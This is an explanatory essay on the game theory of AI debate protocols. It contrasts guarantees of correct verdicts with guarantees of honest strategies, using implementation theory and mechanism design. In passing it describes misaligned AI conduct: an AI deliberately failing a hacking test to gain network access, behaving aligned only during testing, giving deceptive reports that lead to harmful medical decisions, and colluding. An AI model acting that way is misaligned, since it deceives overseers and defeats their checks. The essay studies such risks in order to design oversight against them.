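# Correct verdicts and honest strategies: what an AI debate protocol can guarantee

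## Debate as a game: answers, verdicts, transcripts and strategies

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Researchers have since proved theorems about it, mostly about whether debate produces the right answer. Whether the systems behave honestly during the debate is a separate question, and distinguishing the two questions requires a little game theory.

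Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The problem arises because developers train models by rewarding good outputs, so someone has to tell which outputs are good. A program can check a numerical answer, but checking a whole research project is much harder. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing quantitative social science, which could compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and write up whichever looked most surprising. A reader of the finished paper might never notice, but in a debate, a second AI system would have a reason to find the problem and point the judge to it. More than 100 contributors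 to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) named better debate protocols as a research frontier, but warned that debate might not scale to superhuman systems. Scalable oversight protocols are still a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

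### The 2018 protocol

The game that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each agent's reward is its chance of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

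The judge also needs instructions, and the paper's suggestion is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

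This debate does not cover beaches or Hawaii. The full case for any answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. The hope is that two strong opponents will pick the path that matters. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end and learn something about who is stronger.

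The arguing is mainly for training. Once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so a user may never see a debate.

The details of the game vary in actual training setups. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate at Google DeepMind to train a language model on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where one model's judgments serve as the reward for another.) The model played both sides, writing a solution as the generator and arguing against it as the critic. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, then voted eight times on which side had won. If six votes went to the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

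In this setup, the judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it. The critic could score only when the generator lost votes, even if the solution was right. In the 2018 version, by contrast, neither agent has a fixed side, and both can defend the same answer.

### Strategies and equilibria

A much smaller game can illustrate the vocabulary. A sealed box contains a ring. Alice and Bob know this, but the judge does not. Alice says either "ring" or "empty", and Bob then accepts or disputes her answer. If Bob accepts, the judge rules for Alice. If Bob disputes, the judge opens the box and rules for whoever was right.

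| Alice's answer | Bob's reply | Judge rules for | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ring" (true) | accepts | Alice | 1 | −1 |
| "ring" (true) | disputes | Alice | 1 | −1 |
| "empty" (false) | accepts | Alice | 1 | −1 |
| "empty" (false) | disputes | Bob | −1 | 1 |

This is a **zero-sum game**, since the two payoffs in every row add up to zero.

A **strategy** specifies what a player would do in every situation the rules allow. Alice's strategy is her choice of answer. Bob's strategy includes a reply to "ring" and a reply to "empty", even if Alice never says "empty". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines a strategy for oversight protocols in general as a function that takes the question and all the messages an agent has sent or received so far, and returns a probability for each possible next message. A trained language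 model is a strategy in this sense because it will produce some reply to any debate it is shown, including debates that never came up in training.

An **equilibrium** (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose Alice answers "ring" and Bob plans to accept any answer. Alice already gets the highest possible payoff. Bob loses, but he would also lose if he disputed her answer, because it is true. Neither can do better alone, so this is an equilibrium.

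The **equilibrium path** is the sequence of moves that happens when both players follow their equilibrium strategies. Here, Alice says "ring" and Bob accepts. **Off-path behavior** is whatever the strategies prescribe in situations that the equilibrium path never reaches. Bob would also accept "empty", which is a lie. This doesn't lower Bob's payoff, because Alice never tells the lie.

A **subgame-perfect equilibrium** rules out this kind of slack by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. After "empty", Bob gets 1 by disputing and −1 by accepting, so Bob has to dispute. After "ring", Bob can still choose either reply, since both lose.

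A **dominant strategy** does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Saying "ring" is dominant for Alice because it earns 1 against every plan Bob could have.

In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The follower sees the commitment and responds as well as possible, and the leader picks the commitment that does best against that response. Suppose Alice has to hide one mistake in a two-page proof, and Bob has time to check only one page. If Alice commits to always using page one, Bob reads page one and wins. Alice does better by committing to choose the page at random, because Bob then finds the mistake only half the time, whichever page he reads. That commitment, together with a best response from Bob, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Bob has no dominant strategy in this game, because the best page to read depends on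 Alice's strategy.

The difference between these last two concepts has practical consequences for debate. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice leads and Bob follows. For every dishonest Alice, some Bob wins on average, but that Bob can depend on Alice in complicated ways. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol in which honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. They argue that training aimed at a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable.

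### Four things a protocol might get right

"Debate works" could mean at least four things. The **answer** that a debater gives at the start could be right. The **verdict**, the judge's final ruling, could be right. The **transcript**, the messages that the debaters exchange, could be free of falsehood and deception. Or each debater's whole **strategy** could be honest, including in situations that never come up.

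A correct verdict doesn't require a correct answer. If Alice says "empty" and Bob disputes it, the answer is wrong but the verdict is right. In a harder debate, Alice might give a true answer and the judge might wrongly rule against her because of a bad objection. Both matter to a developer, because the verdict sets the reward during training, and people who later use the trained system without the debate get only the answer.

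A debate can also reach the right verdict with a bad transcript. Suppose Alice says "ring" and Bob disputes it. The judge opens the box and correctly rules for Alice, but Bob has made a false accusation. Bob would have lost anyway, so he can make the accusation in equilibrium, even a subgame-perfect one.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which people argued about tricky physics puzzles. One debater had to be honest and the other had to defend a worse answer. The dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework, so a judge checking each claim separately would have found nothing false. The project's aim was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, which is a test of verdicts. Holland and colleagues show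 mathematically that a debater, who usually has many ways to win, can choose among them to convey information about something the judge never asked about.

A guarantee about strategies is the most demanding of the four, because it also covers how a debater would reply to moves that are never made. If Bob accepts every claim and Alice tells the truth, the transcript shows no fault, even though Bob would also have accepted a lie.

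The rest of this discussion distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. **Outcome-level implementation** guarantees a property of the answer or the verdict, such as correctness. **Behavior-level implementation** guarantees a property of the strategies, such as honesty in every statement a debater would make. A guarantee about transcripts falls between the two, since it constrains strategies only along the path of play. Economists call either kind of guarantee "full" if it covers every equilibrium of the game and "partial" if it covers just one.

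In every equilibrium of the box game, Alice says "ring" and the judge rules correctly. If Alice ever said "empty", Bob's best reply would be to dispute it, and Alice would then do better by telling the truth. But the game doesn't guarantee honest behavior, because some of these equilibria include false accusations and in others Bob would let lies go undisputed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explicitly define success by outcome. Under their definition, a debate protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the first debater answers almost all questions correctly. The definition puts no condition on what the second debater says.

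### A theorem about outcomes and a hope about behavior

The 2018 paper contains a claim of each kind, a few pages apart.

The theorem is about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes problems far beyond what anyone could check directly, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast (polynomial-time) judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

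The proof is short. Replace the human with an algorithm H that reads the question q and everything the debaters said, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Alice tries to get a 1 and Bob tries to get a 0. If Alice makes one statement and then Bob makes one, Alice can force a win exactly when there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1. More turns add more layers of the same kind:

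∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ ("there exists") marks Alice's turns and ∀ ("for all") marks Bob's. A standard result in complexity theory is that every PSPACE problem has this form for some fast H and some polynomial number of turns. So the true answer is "yes" exactly when Alice can win against every possible Bob.

Suppose, for example, that the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together determine her count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, this takes about 100 rounds. Apart from the final check,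 the judge only does some addition and subtraction.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the paper presents it as an analogy for debates with human judges.

Irving and colleagues' central claim about debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, they write, one can hope that in all Nash equilibria "both agents try to tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible". They refer to Nash equilibria instead of optimal play because in some versions of the game both agents speak at once, and because models with limited capacity may play as if information were hidden from them even when it is not.

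The theorem establishes who wins, but it does not prove the hope about how both sides will play. The prime-counting game shows why. If Alice gives the correct total and correct counts in every round, Bob must still call one of the two halves wrong each time. Both halves are right, so all his accusations are false. The verdict is correct and both players are playing optimally, even though Bob has said nothing true. In general, when Alice has a winning strategy, the theorem does not restrict what Bob does while losing to it.

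The theorem is also about a slightly different game, in which Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob always argues for "no", so on every question one of them is arguing for the wrong answer. The hope concerns the five-step game, where a debater who sees that the other's answer is right can give the same one. Even a much stronger result about the PSPACE game would not settle what happens in the five-step game.

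Irving and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they separately worry about play that is only close to equilibrium. They do argue that if a debater assigned to be honest beats every debater assigned to lie, then honesty is optimal, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. They tried a version of this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, one claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, and with the liar committed to one false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

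That is good evidence about verdicts in a small game, though the debaters could not fake pixels and so could lie only in the opening claim. It is weaker evidence about behavior, because beating every liar shows that honesty is *an* optimal strategy but not that it is the only one. To establish the hope, one would have to show that whenever a set of strategies includes a dishonest debater, at least one player could gain by switching strategies. The box game has two counterexamples: a Bob who falsely disputes "ring" and a Bob who would accept "empty". In both cases, neither player could gain by switching.

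## How mechanism design separates outcomes from strategies

**Mechanism design** is the study of how to write the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a result the designer wants. Economists in this field distinguished between right outcomes and honest behavior decades before anyone proposed AI debate. The designer usually lacks information that the players have. An auctioneer, for example, does not know how much each bidder would pay. The judge in an AI debate similarly lacks information that the debaters have.

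**Implementation theory** is the part of mechanism design devoted to the study of which goals at least one set of rules could achieve. *A crash course in implementation theory* (Jackson, 2001) briefly introduces its main results, and *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) is a longer introduction with proofs.

### Rules, messages and outcomes

The designer's goal is a **social choice rule**, F, which gives the set of right outcomes, F(θ), for each possible state of the world θ. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, interpret this set as the best outcomes for society. In a debate, the state is the set of facts that settle the question, and F picks the verdict that fits those facts.

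A **mechanism** consists of a set of possible messages for each player and an outcome function h that maps every combination of messages to an outcome. In an election, the messages are ballots and h is the counting rule. In a debate, the messages are the debaters' statements and h is the judge's way of ruling on them.

A mechanism **implements** F in Nash equilibrium if, in every state, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the right ones:

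{h(m) : m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ} = F(θ)

Here m stands for the messages all the players send. This is full implementation, because a single equilibrium with a wrong outcome would violate the equation. The only condition the equation puts on m is that it leads to the right outcome.

Maskin (2007) gives an example in *Mechanism Design* with a different Alice and Bob, who are two energy consumers. An authority must choose one fuel for both. In state 1 they care mostly about the present, and in state 2 they care more about the future. They know the state but the authority does not.

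| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2nd | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3rd | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4th | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It could ask them which state it is and flip a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore flips a coin every time and is right only half the time.

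Maskin's solution has Alice choose Top or Bottom and Bob choose Left or Right at the same time, instead of asking them about the state. A table gives the result for each pair of choices.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then chooses Top because she prefers oil to nuclear, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob then chooses Right because he prefers gas to nuclear, so the outcome is gas. Each state has only one equilibrium, and it gives the correct outcome.

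"Top" is neither true nor false, so nobody in this game is honest or dishonest. The authority could relabel Alice's two buttons so that Top reads "the state is 2" and Bottom reads "the state is 1". Her incentives would stay the same, so in both states she would press a false label and the authority would still get the right fuel. This could be called a code rather than a lie, since anyone who knows the game can work out what her message means. Implementation theory doesn't depend on the answer, because relabeling the messages leaves the equilibrium outcomes unchanged. Maskin and Sjostrom call their notion of implementation "consequentialist" for this reason.

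### Maskin's theorems

Maskin also worked out which social choice rules a mechanism can implement. The main condition is **monotonicity**. If outcome *a* is right in one state, and no player ranks *a* lower relative to any alternative in a second state, then *a* must be right in the second state too.

Every rule that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium has this property. In an equilibrium that leads to *a* in the first state, no player wants to switch messages, because no player can get anything better than *a* by switching. If *a* has not dropped in anyone's ranking in the second state, nobody wants to switch there either, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and still lead to *a*. Therefore *a* has to be right in the second state too.

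A debater wants to win whatever the facts are, so the debaters' rankings are the same in every state. Monotonicity would then require the right verdict to be the same in every state too. So no set of rules can make the verdict track the truth unless the available statements or the judge's rulings depend on the facts. The rulings can depend on the facts in the box game, where the judge can open the box, and in the prime-counting game, where the judge tests the last number.

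Monotonicity is not always sufficient, but *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999) proves that it is sufficient when there are at least three players and the rule also satisfies "no veto power". No veto power means that an outcome is right whenever all the players, or all but one, rank it first.

The mechanism in the proof does ask about the state. Each player announces an outcome, a state and a number.

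- If everyone announces the same outcome and state, and that outcome is right in that state, the planner chooses it.
- If exactly one player dissents, the dissenter's proposal wins only if the dissenter would like it no better than the others' outcome in the state they announced.
- In all other cases, the numbers determine whose proposal wins.

Even here, everyone can lie in equilibrium. Suppose three neighbors all rank gas first in both states, and gas is the right choice in both. The true state is 1, but all three announce gas and state 2. They get the right outcome despite their false reports, and nobody has a reason to dissent because gas is already everyone's favorite.

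The proof allows for such cases. If a unanimous false report is an equilibrium, no player can gain by dissenting alone. A lone dissenter could get any outcome they would rank no higher than *a* in the announced state, so no player prefers any of those outcomes to *a* in the true state. This means *a* has not dropped in anyone's ranking, and monotonicity makes it right in the true state as well.

Implementation theory also allows bad outcomes off the equilibrium path. Maskin and Sjostrom note that some of the mechanisms behind the most general theorems lead to terrible results, such as the destruction of valuable goods, if players leave equilibrium. In theory this does no harm, because players never leave equilibrium. But these mechanisms stop working if the players can renegotiate the bad outcome, which is a particular difficulty when there are only two players.

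### The revelation principle

A mechanism can also ask people for their private information and give them an incentive to tell the truth. In a **direct mechanism**, each player's message is a report of their **type**, meaning everything relevant that they know and want. A direct mechanism **truthfully implements** a rule if honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the outcome the rule prescribes.

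By the **revelation principle**, if any mechanism has an equilibrium with certain outcomes, then some direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium with the same outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom credit Allan Gibbard with first stating the principle, in 1973, for dominant strategies.

Suppose two people bid for a vase in a sealed-bid auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each thinks the other's value for the vase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half of what the vase is worth to them, so someone who values it at $80 bids $40. The vase goes to the person who values it most, even though neither bids their true value.

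The auctioneer could instead ask both people what the vase is worth to them and enter half of each figure as their bid. The person who values it at $80 can then say $80. Reporting $70 would produce a bid of $35, which is no better for that person than $40, because $40 was their equilibrium bid.

The general proof works the same way. Let sᵢ be player i's strategy in some equilibrium of the original mechanism, so that a player of type tᵢ sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ). Build a new mechanism that asks for types, works out the message sᵢ for each report, and applies the original outcome function:

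new outcome = h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ))

Suppose player i could gain by reporting a false type t′ᵢ. Then in the original game, player i could have gained by sending sᵢ(t′ᵢ) instead of sᵢ(tᵢ). That is impossible, because the original strategies were an equilibrium. So honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism.

Bidders are honest only in the new mechanism, though, and still shade their bids in the original auction. Applying the principle to debate would mean replacing the debate with a program that takes full reports from both systems and works out what they would have argued. If equilibrium play in the original debate included misleading statements, the program would generate those too. The reports would also have to include everything relevant that the systems know, and people use debate because a judge can't read that much.

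The principle also does not exclude dishonest equilibria in the new mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a planner who asks at least three agents for the state of the world and ignores a single dissenter. Suppose three witnesses are asked whether a traffic light was red, and the court follows the majority. If all three tell the truth, none of them can change the result by lying, so this is an equilibrium. But if the light was red and all three say it was green, none of them can change the result alone either, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the witnesses are lying and the court reaches the wrong verdict.

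The table puts the two distinctions together, with examples from the games so far.

| | Outcome | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Partial** | At least one equilibrium has the right outcome (the three witnesses) | At least one equilibrium has honest strategies (the three witnesses, the box game) |
| **Full** | Every equilibrium has the right outcome (the energy game, the box game) | Every equilibrium has honest strategies (a lone witness who loses money for any false statement, with a judge who checks them all) |

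The revelation principle gives a partial guarantee of honest reports, and Maskin's theorems give a full guarantee of right outcomes. Neither implies a full guarantee of honest behavior. Two special cases make some of these guarantees easier to obtain. In a zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Scoring rules can make honesty the best strategy for a single statement whose truth later becomes known.

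### Right decisions from partisan reports

Debate needs a connection to the facts, which evidence can provide. A debater can show a receipt only if it exists, so the available messages now depend on the state. The classic study is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), in which people with a stake in a decision give the decision maker verifiable information. They can leave things out or be vague, but they cannot get away with a false statement.

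A sophisticated decision maker may need only one interested party to learn the truth. Suppose you are buying a used phone, and the seller has a test showing that the battery holds 90% of its original charge. If the seller says "at least 70%", you can assume exactly 70% and offer a low price. The seller then does better by showing you the full result. This works if you know that the seller wants a high price and has a test to show. If the seller might never have tested the battery, they could be silent because they have no result to show.

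Competition can help a less sophisticated decision maker. Suppose an arbitrator has to set an insurance payment equal to the cost of repairing a roof. The homeowner wants a high payment, the insurer wants a low one, and both have the builder's invoice for $5,000. The homeowner gains by producing the invoice if the arbitrator is about to award $3,000, and the insurer gains by producing it if the award is about to be $8,000. Any wrong payment therefore gives one side a reason to reveal the true cost. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition, from Milgrom and Roberts, that in every state of the world some informed party wants that state to be known.

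This result is about the decision, and it still allows plenty of misleading behavior. The homeowner might open with genuine photographs of the worst corner of the roof, hoping for $8,000. The insurer then produces the invoice, and the arbitrator awards $5,000. The photographs neither helped nor hurt the homeowner. The parties don't lie outright because the arbitrator is assumed to be able to verify every statement, not because they are competing.

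The argument needs several other assumptions. The evidence has to exist, and whoever benefits from showing it must have it. The arbitrator has to understand it and act on it. The two sides must not collude, for example by agreeing on $8,000 and splitting the extra money at the expense of the insurer's shareholders. Their interests must also be sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that without some such condition, competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker.

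For AI debate, the most doubtful of these assumptions is that the judge can understand the evidence. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the honest debater knew the truth but had no evidence as clear as an invoice to rebut a misleading framework.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Escudé (2023) studies a sender who gathers information in secret and has limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, though the sender may not have discovered everything available. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies senders who can lie, but for whom lying carries a penalty. In its model, the only protocol that is efficient, robust to collusion and free of needless complexity is public and adversarial, like debate.

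Without verification, a misaligned AI system can lead a designer to a harmful decision. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a designer who knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The designer gives an AI system a patient attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the treatment's success. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger. A misaligned system can report that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches what the designer already knows. The designer then treats the 60% of patients whom the treatment cannot help.

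A second AI system could contradict this report, but its own report would match the known average equally well. The designer would need further evidence to tell the two reports apart, such as a small trial in the larger group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* research agenda lists verifiable disclosure among the tools the institute hopes researchers will apply to AI. It also includes the question of under what assumptions debate protocols fail.

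### When the players also act

In all these games, the players send messages and someone else carries out the decision. The energy authority buys the fuel, and the arbitrator orders the payment. AI agents increasingly carry out decisions themselves, by running code or placing trades, which makes their behavior part of the outcome.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to such agents. An agent's type now includes which actions it can take, what it wants, what it believes, and how good its information about the world will be.

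1. The agent reports its type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which says what to do for each signal the agent might receive about the world.
3. The agent privately receives its signal.
4. The agent takes any action it is capable of, and receives a reward that depends on its report, its action and the state of the world.

The "report" can be any pre-deployment behavior the designer responds to, such as a score on a safety test. The reward can be minus infinity, which amounts to forbidding the action.

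The mechanism now has to secure **honesty** about the type and **obedience** to the plan. It also has to deter the two kinds of cheating in combination. An agent might deliberately fail a hacking test, receive open network access because it seems harmless, and then use the skill it hid. Leaving the state of the world out of the notation, the condition is

E[u(a) + r(t, a)] ≥ E[u(a′) + r(t′, a′)]

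Here u is what the agent itself gets from an action and r is the designer's reward. On the left, the agent reports its true type t and takes the recommended action a. On the right, it makes any available report t′ and then takes any available action a′. Because the agent gets its signal before acting, obedience has to be worthwhile after every signal.

Some reports are available only to some agents. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide capabilities it has but cannot fake ones it lacks. For example, a model that can write working exploits can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but a model without the skill cannot pass. The same limit does not apply to preferences, because a misaligned agent may be able to behave like an aligned one throughout testing.

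Under their revelation principle, direct mechanisms with honest, obedient agents and feasible plans can achieve exactly the outcomes that mechanisms in general can achieve in equilibrium. The proof follows the earlier one. It starts from an equilibrium of any mechanism and builds a direct mechanism from it. When an agent reports a type, the direct mechanism sends the message that this type would have sent and recommends the actions that this type would have taken. If an agent could gain by reporting another type and disobeying, it could have gained in the original game by sending that type's message and taking the same actions. That message would have been available, because an agent that can imitate another type has all of that type's messages. Conversely, every direct mechanism is a mechanism, so direct mechanisms add no new outcomes.

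Honest reports don't always help the designer. In one of the paper's examples, the designer tests an agent and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if they had known the agent's capability and bias from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer can do no better than to skip the test and give every agent the same permissions.

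This framework still separates outcomes from strategies, but less sharply. An outcome records the state, the agent's type and its action, so disobedience that changes the action changes the outcome. The outcome doesn't include messages, so two mechanisms that lead to the same actions count as equally good, even if the agents lie in one and tell the truth in the other.

The guarantee is also partial, because Bergemann and colleagues require only that the intended behavior be one equilibrium, possibly among several. They describe robust full implementation as "important and left for future work", and expect that work on full implementation could help deter collusion between agents.

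A stronger result holds in one simplified example, where a weak monitor chooses how to reward a stronger agent. The monitor may be biased, but it can observe the agent's bias. The designer can restrict the reward schemes so that the monitor has a single best choice, and under that scheme the agent's single best action is the one the human wants. This guarantees the agent's actions for every combination of biases and every state of the world in the model, without requiring an honest account of those actions.

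## Why every equilibrium of a zero-sum debate gives the same verdict

A debate can have many equilibria, and a developer can't choose which one training will reach, so a useful guarantee has to cover all of them. This is much easier in a zero-sum game, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

### The value of a game

Write u(A, B) for Alice's expected payoff when she plays strategy A and Bob plays strategy B. Bob's payoff is −u(A, B), so he wants u to be low. Suppose that (A, B) and (A′, B′) are both equilibria. Then

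u(A, B) ≥ u(A′, B) ≥ u(A′, B′)

Alice can't gain by switching from A to A′ against B, which gives the left inequality. Bob can't lower her payoff by switching from B′ to B against A′, which gives the right one. The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives

u(A′, B′) ≥ u(A, B′) ≥ u(A, B)

The two lines can both hold only if all four payoffs are equal. Their common size is the **value** of the game, v.

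It follows that (A, B′) is an equilibrium too. Alice can get at most v against B′, because (A′, B′) is an equilibrium, and Bob can't hold her below v when she plays A, because (A, B) is an equilibrium. So (A, B′) gives her exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, call such equilibria interchangeable. A developer could therefore train Alice in one run and Bob in another, and if each learned an equilibrium strategy, those strategies would form an equilibrium.

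In games that aren't zero-sum, a player's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) describes a couple who want to see a film together but prefer different films. Going together to her film is an equilibrium, and so is going together to his, but she gets a payoff of 2 at her film and 1 at his. If each of them acts on a different equilibrium, they go to different films and both get 0.

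An equilibrium strategy also guarantees Alice at least the value v on average, whatever strategy Bob plays. Shoham and Leyton-Brown trace this result to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. Infinite games may not have one. If Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by naming a higher number. A debate with limits on the number and length of messages is finite, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate protocols to have finite sets of strategies.

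### From the value to the verdict

Suppose that winning pays 1 and losing pays −1, and that Alice wins with probability p. Her expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Setting this equal to v gives

p = (1 + v)/2

A value of 0.5, for example, means that Alice wins 75% of the time in every equilibrium.

If v = 1, every path that equilibrium play can reach ends in a ruling for Alice. If she lost with some probability q above zero, her expected payoff would be 1 − 2q, which is less than 1. By the same reasoning, every such path ends in a ruling for Bob if v = −1.

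In the PSPACE game, one debater always has a strategy that wins against every opposing strategy, so the value is either 1 or −1. Since Alice is assigned "yes" and Bob "no", the winner determines the verdict. All equilibria therefore lead to the same verdict with certainty.

When v is strictly between −1 and 1, only the odds of each verdict are the same across equilibria. If the payoff is an average over many questions, debaters who can tailor their play to each question face a separate game on each one, with its own value. If they can't, different equilibria may give different verdicts on the same question. Suppose Alice is a small model that can learn to win on either history questions or chemistry questions, but not both. She might have one equilibrium strategy that loses every chemistry debate and another that loses every history debate, with the same overall win rate.

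### When the true answer wins

In the five-step game from 2018, neither debater has a fixed side. Both choose from the same list of answers, and the rules can treat them alike, for example by drawing lots for who speaks first. When the rules do treat them alike, the game's value v is 0, because swapping the debaters' names changes v to −v but leaves the game the same, so v = −v.

Each debater therefore wins half the time in every equilibrium, whether the answers are true or false. Suppose the debaters are asked for the capital of Australia and can answer "Canberra" or "Sydney". Let g(a, b) be the expected payoff of a debater who answers a against an opponent who answers b, if both then argue as well as they can.

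| Judge | g(Canberra, Sydney) | Answers in equilibrium | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually follows the evidence | 0.2 | Both say Canberra | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | Any combination | 0 |
| Always picks the bigger city | −1 | Both say Sydney | 0 |

Even a rational judge can learn nothing from a debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyzes a model of competitive debate in which the debaters want only to persuade and face no penalty for anything they say. In equilibrium, the judge makes as many errors as with no debate.

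To get correct answers, we need a further premise, which is that the true answer t strictly beats every false one:

g(t, a) > 0 for every false answer a

Given this premise, both debaters answer t in every equilibrium. Suppose Bob sometimes answers falsely in an equilibrium. If Alice switched to always answering t and arguing as well as possible, she would get at least 0 on average when Bob answers t and more than 0 when he answers falsely, so her overall payoff would be above 0. But her equilibrium payoff is 0, since that is the value of the game. She could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The same argument applies to Alice's answers.

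In the first row of the table, "Canberra" beats "Sydney" 60% of the time. If Bob says "Sydney" in one debate out of ten, Alice gains 0.02 per debate on average by always saying "Canberra". In theory, any gain rules out Bob's strategy as an equilibrium strategy, though a gain this small may have no effect in training.

A tie between the right and wrong answers does not guarantee that debaters will give the right one. If "Sydney" does as well as "Canberra", a debater loses nothing by saying "Sydney". *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves a similar point about a game in which two language models compete to write the response that people prefer. In that game, every equilibrium is guaranteed to select a response that beats all the others only if losing a comparison scores strictly less than tying it.

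The true answer also has to beat every false answer. Suppose that "Canberra" beats "Sydney", "Sydney" beats "Melbourne" and "Melbourne" beats "Canberra", all by the same margin. As in rock-paper-scissors, each debater then gives each answer a third of the time in equilibrium, so two-thirds of the answers are wrong. Cycles among the false answers are harmless if the true answer beats them all. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses, three of which beat each other in a cycle. The fourth beats them with only 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, but it is still the only response that either model gives in equilibrium.

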